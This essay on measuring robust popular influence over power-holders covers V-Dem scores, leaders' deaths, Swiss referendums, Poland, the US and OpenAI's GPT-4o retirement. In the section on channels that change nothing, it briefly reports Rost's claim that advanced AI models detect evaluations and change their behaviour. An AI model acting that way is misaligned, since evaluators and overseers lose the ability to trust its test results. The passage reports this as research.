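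In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues combine the two approaches by working out how observable facts correspond to experts' scores. If the same facts always produce the same score, experts can't mark a country down in 2022 for something they would have overlooked in 2005. But abuses that leave no observable trace will not affect the new score.

The philosopher of science Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes three aspects of objectivity in this dispute. A similar distinction applies to scoring influence, because a score that everyone can verify may still measure the wrong thing. Incumbents' defeats are good evidence of voters' influence, since few incumbents want to lose, and a president who leaves office after losing has probably met a real constraint. Victories are much harder to interpret, because a popular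 president and one who has frightened off every serious rival may both win with 60% of the vote.

### A rubric for AI governance

Ratings can also help compare arrangements that are too new or too varied for a long series of data. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements on six dimensions, including non-domination. For that dimension, he asks whether the people affected keep effective control by contesting decisions, and gives each arrangement one of four answers.

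An arrangement is strong if people have clear rights to contest and accessible procedures that they have demonstrably used. It is adequate if those rights have only minor practical limits. It is strained if channels exist formally but people face serious barriers, such as a lack of information or money, and failing if no effective channel exists.

The table also includes his ratings for accountability and for what he calls corrigibility, meaning how well outside bodies can correct or stop the system.

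| Arrangement | Non-domination | Accountability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in American courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| American regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Strained | Strong | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
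| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained |

Rost includes nuclear inspections because people often propose them as a model for AI. Medical devices do best on non-domination partly because they allow exit. Patients can seek another diagnosis, and doctors can disregard the software. Defendants can't inspect the sentencing program or challenge its inputs except through an ordinary appeal. Voluntary commitments fail because the companies can revise them without anyone else's agreement.

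The reasons for the ratings are more useful than the ratings themselves. Four of the six arrangements are rated "strained", which puts a defendant awaiting sentence in the same category as a country that has no nuclear weapons. Only rights that people have used can get the top rating. This excludes rights that exist only on paper, but it would also exclude a right so effective that nobody ever needed to use it.

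The ratings for corrigibility give companies some credit for goodwill. The UK institute, which tests advanced models, is rated "failing" because it can't make companies do anything. Voluntary commitments are rated higher, as "strained", because companies can correct themselves and sometimes have, even though no outside institution can compel a company to change or withdraw a model under these commitments. Rost acknowledges that a reviewer could argue for "failing", which would be the right rating for measuring robust influence.

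Rost acknowledges that he made all the ratings himself, using a framework he also designed, and that three of the 36 are borderline. The ratings assess how arrangements are designed more than how well they perform. Six cases also can't show whether control gets harder as AI systems become more capable. The number of dimensions rated strained or failing is 3 for sentencing software, 1 for medical devices, 3 for the AI Act, 4 for the UK institute and 6 for voluntary commitments. This apparent trend depends heavily on voluntary commitments, which combine some of the most capable systems with the weakest institutions. Rost therefore offers his patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

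### Combining three scores into one

Rost's scale for accountability has three conditions: information about conduct must reach an outside body, and that body must be able to demand a justification and to impose consequences. If any of these is absent, the arrangement fails, however good the other two are. This rule is sensible for steps that depend on one another, but contestation, exit and veto may not be related in that way.

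Suppose we score each feature by the probability that it would protect an employee from a hostile employer, and that one employee's contestation scores 0.8, her exit 0.7 and her veto 0. There are at least four ways to combine these scores.

| Rule | Score | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | She needs all three, and the weakest fails first |
| Mean | 0.5 | Each feature covers a different third of the employer's decisions |
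| Maximum | 0.8 | Any one is enough, and contestation works whenever exit does |
| At least one works | 0.94 | Any one is enough, and they fail independently |

The last figure comes from multiplying the chances of failure. Contestation fails 20% of the time, exit 30% and the veto always, so all three fail together 6% of the time.

The same three numbers can therefore justify any score from 0 to 0.94, depending on whether the features can replace one another, which depends on what the person wants. Suppose a tenant has these scores and her landlord plans to demolish her building. If she just wants a decent place to live, another flat will do, and her lack of a veto hardly matters. If she wants to stay in this building, another flat is no help, and a tribunal that would probably rule for her is useless if the landlord can demolish the building before the hearing. She needs both the right to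 challenge the demolition and the power to delay it, and she lacks the power to delay it, so her score should be 0.

When every feature is necessary but they fail independently, even the minimum score overstates the chance that they all work. If the tenant's veto score rose to 0.5, the minimum of her tribunal and veto scores would be 0.5, but the chance that both worked would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

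V-Dem compromises in its index of electoral democracy by averaging a weighted mean of the components with their product. With equal weights, this method would give the tenant 0.25. A single zero lowers the score without reducing it to zero, which is reasonable for ranking countries. But 0.25 isn't the probability of anything that could happen to her. Henisz avoided this problem by deriving the formula for his index of political constraints from a model of how vetoes interact.

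Taking a mean causes another problem when the scores began as words, because the ranking can depend on which numbers replace the words. Suppose one company is strong on contestation and failing on exit, while another is strained on both. If failing, strained, adequate and strong count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the first company has the higher mean, 1.5 to 1. If strained counts as 2 and adequate as 2.5 instead, the second has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5. The minimum and the maximum avoid this problem as long as each word means the same thing for both companies, because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

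Publishing the three scores separately avoids most of these choices. If someone needs a single number, it should come with a note on whose problem it describes and which features could each solve that problem alone.

### Channels that change nothing

Once a score affects a power-holder's reputation, loans or licences, the power-holder has a reason to improve the score without giving up any power. Suppose the agency from the earlier example, whose one appeals process corrects 43 of 1,000 wrong decisions a year, adds a helpline, a customer panel and an ombudsman it can dismiss. An index that counts channels rises from 1 to 4, while the number of corrections stays at 43. Corrections could even fall if claimants try the helpline first and miss the deadline for an appeal.

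Each way of combining scores can be gamed differently. An employer that cares only about the mean can raise the employee's contestation score from 0.8 to 1 and gain nearly 0.07 without giving her a veto. Under the maximum, it can abolish her exit entirely and still score 0.8. Under the minimum, her score is already 0, so the employer could take away her exit and her right to contest without lowering it. The minimum gives an employer a reason to improve only if it is willing to fix the worst feature.

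Padding can also do harm. Chilton and Versteeg argue that a long list of rights lets a government choose which ones to honour, because it can't afford them all and some conflict with others. It can also use one right as an excuse for violating another. They give the example of Russia, whose 1993 constitution has an unusually long list of rights. Vladimir Putin's government later cited its protection of religion, children and human dignity to justify restricting free speech and gender equality. Citizens find it harder to unite against a violation when the government can cite the same constitution to defend it.

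This can happen without anyone planning it, since well-meaning drafters can write a list that a later ruler exploits. Public opinion may do little to discourage padding such lists. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans shortly before a referendum on a new constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights. Most respondents planned to vote against it, yet they thought that having more rights was better and saw no trade-off between the number of rights and how well the government would protect them.

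A scorer can make padding less rewarding by giving no credit for a new channel until it has overturned a decision that the power-holder wanted to keep. This would be unfair to a tribunal that has few cases because officials fear it and avoid mistakes, so the scorer also needs a way to test rarely used channels. Volunteers could submit genuine complaints of known merit and record the outcomes, much as Chen, Pan and Xu tested Chinese counties with requests for help.

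The test works only if the power-holder can't recognise it. An agency that spots the volunteers can treat them well and everyone else badly. AI systems may be especially good at spotting tests. According to Rost, advanced models can detect evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and change their behaviour in response. He doubts that full access to a model's parameters and training records would solve the problem.

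Random selection helps against power-holders who prepare for inspections. Suppose there are 50 things a scorer might check, and an agency has made 10 of them work just to pass inspection. If the scorer always checks those 10, the agency gets full marks. If the scorer picks 5 of the 50 at random after the year has ended, the chance that all 5 are among the agency's 10 is about 1 in 8,400. But scores from different years then rest on different checks, so a rise may come from an easier draw. Making more checks each year would reduce that problem but take more work.

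## Testing influence when the power-holder changes

Random checks can show whether an agency's channels work under its present director, but not whether they would keep working under a worse one. Observers can sometimes find out when a director retires, a government loses an election or a ruler dies.

If contestation, exit and veto indicate influence that does not depend on goodwill, places that scored high on them before a change of ruler should stay more responsive afterwards than places that scored low. To test this, a researcher would score the features before the change, measure responsiveness before and after it, and compare how much responsiveness each place lost. The features have to be scored beforehand because a new ruler who packed the courts might lower both the score and the responsiveness, and the two would then look connected even if the earlier score had predicted nothing.

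The successor also has to be less sympathetic than the predecessor. Suppose an observer thinks a country's courts are equally likely to bind any ruler or to work only because the present ruler lets them. If the next ruler is just as kind, people will probably keep their influence either way, so the observer learns nothing. Under a hostile ruler, people might keep their influence 80% of the time if the courts bind any ruler and 10% of the time if they don't. Seeing people keep it should then raise the observer's confidence that the courts bind any ruler from 50% to about 89%.

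Finally, the change of ruler must be unrelated to what people want. Voters who have come to want a hospital may elect a governor who promises one. If the hospital opens, they have influenced the outcome by choosing the governor, but this doesn't show whether they would have got it under a governor who didn't want it. Coups can also mislead, because they are more likely when the economy is doing badly, which changes what people need and what a government can afford. If countries with weak courts have more coups, a researcher could blame the courts for damage that the recession did.

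### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office. They found 105 such deaths in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. Of the remaining 77 deaths, all from illness or accident, 57 had usable data on economic growth.

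For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, since some successors were better and some were worse, and the average change was almost exactly zero. But the changes in both directions were larger than the same countries usually experienced. Jones and Olken measured this with a ratio, *J*, which would be about 1 if leaders made no difference:

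$$J = 1 + \frac{T\,\theta^2(1-\rho)}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *T* is the five years on each side of the death, *σ* is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, and *ρ* is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next's. *θ* is how much annual growth changes when a leader's quality rises by one standard deviation. Across the 57 deaths, *J* was 1.31. If the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated, *θ* is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a very large effect for one person.

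In China, economic growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and 2.4% after his death.

The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00, so their deaths made no detectable difference. Among the autocrats, growth changed markedly after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, but not after the deaths of 15 whose countries had them. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders.

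The timing of the deaths seems to have been unrelated to the economy, because earlier growth didn't predict them. Jones and Olken also found no effect when they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier. The difference between autocrats and democrats is less certain. Chance alone typically moves *J* by about 0.3 in either direction with 22 deaths, and by nearly as much with 29. The gap of 0.62 between the two groups is therefore only about one and a half times its typical chance variation.

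A random date of death doesn't make the choice of successor random, either. When a democratic prime minister dies, the same party usually picks a colleague with similar views. If that made *ρ* 0.75, *J* would be only 1.08 even if leaders mattered as much in democracies as they do on average across all 57 deaths, and 22 deaths are too few to distinguish 1.08 from 1. Jones and Olken acknowledge that democracies and autocracies differ in both how they choose leaders and how they constrain them, and that the two are hard to separate.

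Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, later estimated each leader's own contribution to growth and found that few were statistically significant. This is compatible with the finding that leaders matter in general, but it means that an outsider often can't tell from growth figures whether a particular successor was better or worse, which the change-of-ruler test requires knowing.

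### Why growth is an indirect measure

An economy can grow without people getting what they want, since they may prefer clean rivers or shorter working hours to a larger economy. An autocrat can also deliver growth without listening to anyone.

Leader effects can still put an upper bound on robust influence. Suppose people want a clinic, and a change of ruler cuts their chance of getting it from 0.9 to 0.5. Sensitivity under the new ruler can then be at most 0.5, even if he would never build a clinic that people opposed. But if the chance stays at 0.9 under both rulers, sensitivity could be anywhere from slightly below 0 to 0.9, because both rulers might build the clinic whatever people thought of it.

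A large leader effect is therefore evidence against robust influence, and a small one is only weak evidence for it. On this reasoning, Jones and Olken's data count against robust influence in the autocracies. The democracies could have responsive governments, or governments so constrained by rules and coalitions that neither the leader nor the public could change much. Jones and Olken similarly suggest that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies but also obstructed Deng Xiaoping's successful ones.

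### When Swiss governments disagree with voters

A study of Switzerland comes closer to measuring responsiveness, though it uses disagreement between governments and voters rather than a change of ruler. A government that disagrees with most voters about smoking bans is an unsympathetic power-holder on that issue.

All 26 Swiss cantons let citizens force a vote on a new law (a referendum) or propose one of their own (an initiative), but some require more signatures or allow less time to collect them. In *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy*, Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) used these differences to study ten policies, including progressive taxes, votes for foreigners and smoking bans. For each of the 260 combinations of canton and policy, they checked whether the law matched what the majority wanted.

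They surveyed 1,507 voters across the country, which left very few in the smaller cantons, so they estimated how opinion varied with age, sex, education and type of neighbourhood. They then combined these estimates with census figures to work out the likely majority opinion in each canton. They estimated governments' positions in a similar way from the answers of 431 cantonal politicians.

Their model explains why the size of the disagreement should matter. Suppose the government wants a new law and a share *x* of voters supports it. Forcing a referendum costs voters *c* in effort and campaigning. If they let the law pass, they lose 1 − *x*, and if they defeat it, they lose *x* + *c*. They will therefore force a vote only if

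$$x \le \frac{1-c}{2}$$

When *c* is 0.35, voters will fight any law with less than 32.5% support. When *c* is 0.5, they will fight only laws with less than 25%. A law with 30% support would fail in the first canton and pass in the second. A law with 45% support would pass in both, although most voters oppose it. Direct democracy protects people best against decisions they strongly dislike, because those are the decisions worth collecting signatures against.

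The results mostly fit the model. When the government and the majority were on the same side, laws matched majority opinion about 17 percentage points more often in cantons with extensive direct democracy than in those with very little (95% confidence interval almost exactly 0 to 35). When the government and the majority were on opposite sides and ten points apart, for example with 55% support among voters and 45% in the government, the difference between cantons was about 41 points (interval 17 to 58).

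Leemann and Wasserfallen say that direct democracy has no effect when the two sides agree, but the interval around the estimate of 17 points is too wide to establish that. There is good evidence that the effect grows with disagreement. The increase was about 24 points, with an interval from 3 to 43.

Whether a canton had voted on a policy in the previous three years made no detectable difference. This suggests that governments mostly gave way in advance, so counting referendums would miss most of what the right to call one achieves.

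Cantons with more cooperative politicians might have adopted easier rules. To address this, Leemann and Wasserfallen used each canton's rules at the end of the nineteenth century to predict its present ones, and got nearly the same results. Today's politicians can't have caused rules that old. But a long tradition of civic participation could have produced both the old rules and today's attentive governments, and this method wouldn't rule that out.

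They also cite several American studies that found no such effect. They argue that this is because American politics runs mostly along one line from left to right, so elections already deal with most disagreements, whereas Swiss voters often agree with their government on taxes but disagree with it on cultural questions. They present their evidence for this as suggestive.

The Swiss evidence is encouraging for robust influence because citizens' right to demand a vote had the most effect where goodwill was least able to explain the result. But every government in the study accepted that it had to hold a vote when citizens collected enough signatures, and to obey the result. A government willing to discard the signatures would be a much harder test.

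### Falling scores under an unchanged constitution

Poland had a government of that harder kind after the Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election. The party lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so the text did not change. The president refused to swear in judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the new parliament elected its own judges. When the Tribunal ruled in March 2016 that the government's law reorganising it was unconstitutional, the prime minister's office refused to publish the ruling. By the end of that year, government appointees controlled the Tribunal.

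V-Dem's scores for Poland fell, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now lists the country among those recovering from a decline over the past decade.

They also report that the index of legislative constraints on the US president lost a third of its value in 2025, Donald Trump's first year back in office, and reached its lowest point in more than a hundred years. According to Pew Research Center, V-Dem's overall score for American liberal democracy had been at least 0.80 until 2017 and was 0.57 in 2025, the lowest since 1965. These declines happened without any change to the text of the Constitution, which was last amended in 1992.

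Neither case is a clean test, since voters chose both governments and may have wanted some of what followed. In both cases, the constraints behind the earlier high scores may have been real until the new governments dismantled them. Or the scores may have partly recorded earlier governments' restraint, as the objection by Glaeser and his co-authors implies. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) takes the first view of the American case, in which an executive enlarged its powers and weakened the checks on itself.

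The best evidence comes from the first conflict between a government and an institution meant to constrain it. If the government had to replace judges before it could do what it wanted, the judges had been an obstacle, but if it ignored them without consequence, their influence had depended on its cooperation.

In Poland, the Law and Justice government elected in 2015 refused to publish some of the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings and, within a year, took over the Tribunal. Publication had always depended on the prime minister's office, and earlier governments had published rulings they disliked, so the earlier scores partly reflected those governments' restraint. But the government's effort to take over the Tribunal suggests that a hostile Tribunal could still have obstructed it. When the same party governed from 2005 to 2007, the Tribunal struck down much of its law on vetting people for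 links to the Communist secret police, and the government accepted the ruling. The party then led a weaker government in an unstable coalition, so it may have accepted the ruling because it thought it couldn't get away with defying it.

The return of a friendly government also tests a score, which should jump back at once if it reflected only goodwill. In Poland, a coalition that wanted independent courts took office in December 2023. But judges appointed under the old government stayed in their posts, and successive presidents backed by Law and Justice could veto the coalition's bills. Nord and colleagues still class the country as recovering two years later. We would expect a slow recovery if the previous government had done lasting damage.

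The American case is also harder to interpret because the president's own party controlled both houses of Congress in 2025. A legislature that agrees with the president has little reason to investigate him, much as an absorbed veto adds no constraint. But the same party also controlled both houses during Trump's first two years as president, when the scores were higher than in 2025. Party control alone therefore can't explain the fall, unless the party's legislators had become more dependent on him in the meantime.

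Particular decisions could also help here. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Any earlier president could have tried this, and Congress kept every power it needed to respond. That part of the fall seems to reflect a president no longer holding back more than the removal of a constraint. The dismissals left the agencies with fewer independent investigators, and a president with more goodwill would inherit that damage.

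V-Dem recalculates its scores for every year whenever it publishes new data, so the current score for 2023 may include some hindsight. A test of what the scores predicted therefore needs an edition published before the power-holder changed. Experts assess some indicators only in national election years, according to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service. Nord and colleagues describe the electoral side of American democracy as stable "for now", but those election indicators could not have fallen in 2025 whatever happened. The first new assessment will follow the midterm elections of November 2026.

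### The model that OpenAI withdrew twice

A company can reverse a decision under the same leaders. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time the company went ahead. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming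 interface.

One explanation is that users had influence in August and had lost it by February. Another is that OpenAI followed its users both times, because nearly all of them had moved on by February.

The 0.1% usage figure is weaker evidence for the rival account than it seems, because most users could not have chosen GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people.

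The other 99.9% chose different models, but most of them were probably indifferent to whether this one stayed. They may have gained a little from the retirement, since OpenAI says it lets the company concentrate on the models most people use. OpenAI also says it had made newer models warmer and more customisable in response to the August complaints. So the retirement may well have been reasonable, and the people who disliked it had still gained something by protesting.

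But the same facts fit a company that gave way when it had more to lose. In August the complaints came from paying customers during a major launch. By February the company could lose the people who were still complaining without much harm. The extra seven weeks for business customers fit this account too, although those customers may simply have needed longer to rebuild their tools.

Users had the same formal position in August and February. They had no body to appeal to and no veto. They could cancel their subscriptions, but no other company could offer them GPT-4o, because it isn't an open-weight model. Contestation, exit and veto would have scored equally low both times, so the model's return in August would have looked like an exception. Its return is weak evidence of robust influence at best, since the company kept the power to withdraw the model again and did so six months later. Cancellations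 by regular GPT-4o users in each period would be more informative than the 0.1% figure, because they would indicate what the company stood to lose.

### Proxies and direct measures compared

Each method misses something that another can detect.

| Method | What it detects | When it misleads | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring contestation | Whether people can get a decision reversed | The power-holder controls the forum, or few people can afford to use it | Low from statutes, high from case files | Days to months |
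| Scoring exit | How badly a power-holder can treat people before they leave | The power-holder can block the way out or make the alternative worse | Moderate | Weeks |
| Scoring vetoes | Which changes people can stop | The default is bad, or the power-holder can replace the veto-holder | Low | Days |
| Expert ratings | How well checks work at present | Experts mistake restraint for constraint | High to produce, free to use | Yearly |
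| Comparing policies with polls | Whether outcomes follow opinion | Groups agree, or the ruler shares their tastes | High | Years |
| Experiments on officials | How officials respond to a particular request | Officials spot the test, or the request costs them little | Moderate | Weeks to months |
| Natural experiments | What happens when people gain power | Something else changed at the same time | Low if records exist | Years |
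| Change of power-holder | Whether influence survives a new disposition | The successor resembles the predecessor, or people chose the successor | Low for each case | Decades, for enough cases |

An observer can record a veto power the day the law granting it passes, whereas Gilens's method involved waiting four years to see whether each policy changed. Jones and Olken needed 55 years of data to find 57 usable cases of leaders' deaths. So when an institution is new, such as a regulator of AI companies, observers often have only proxies like veto power at first.

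The more important difference is that direct measures overstate people's influence when the ruler is kind, while proxies overstate it when rights exist only on paper. If a place scores well on both, its people are therefore more likely to have influence that doesn't depend on goodwill than if it scores well on only one.

### Using both

An assessment could start by measuring the people's influence directly, limited as far as possible to issues on which they and the power-holder disagree. This excludes cases where the people get their way because the power-holder wants the same thing, but it still includes cases where the power-holder gives way out of kindness.

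The next step is to ask, for each decision on which the power-holder gave way, what would have happened if he had refused. Somebody might have reversed the decision, blocked it or left, though he might have been able to remove that person first. If nothing would have happened, the influence depends on goodwill. Otherwise, the observer can estimate how much of the influence would remain under a hostile successor, and should say which kinds of hostility the estimate covers.

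The two rulers from the opening example show why both steps matter, and a third is also useful. Ruler C works under the same courts and vetoes as B but, like the council that closed both libraries, has learned to obey every ruling without giving people anything they want.

| | Sensitivity today | Could people act if refused? | Estimate under a hostile successor | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
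| Ruler A | 0.8 | No | 0 | Depends on goodwill |
| Ruler B | 0.5 | Yes | 0.4 | Moderate and probably robust |
| Ruler C | 0.05 | Yes | About 0.05 | Restraint with little influence |

A direct measure alone would rank A first, and proxies alone couldn't distinguish B from C. The estimate of 0.4 for B is the least certain number in the table because nobody has seen B's successor, so the classification should keep the word "probably" until somebody does.

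When the ruler changes, the observer can measure sensitivity again. If B's successor is hostile and sensitivity is still about 0.4, the estimate has passed a real test. If it drops to 0.1, the courts and vetoes needed more cooperation from the ruler than the estimate assumed, and the observer should also lower the estimates for countries with similar courts and vetoes. If A's successor is just as kind and sensitivity stays at 0.8, A's country should keep its old classification, though its people may doubt it after two good rulers in a row.
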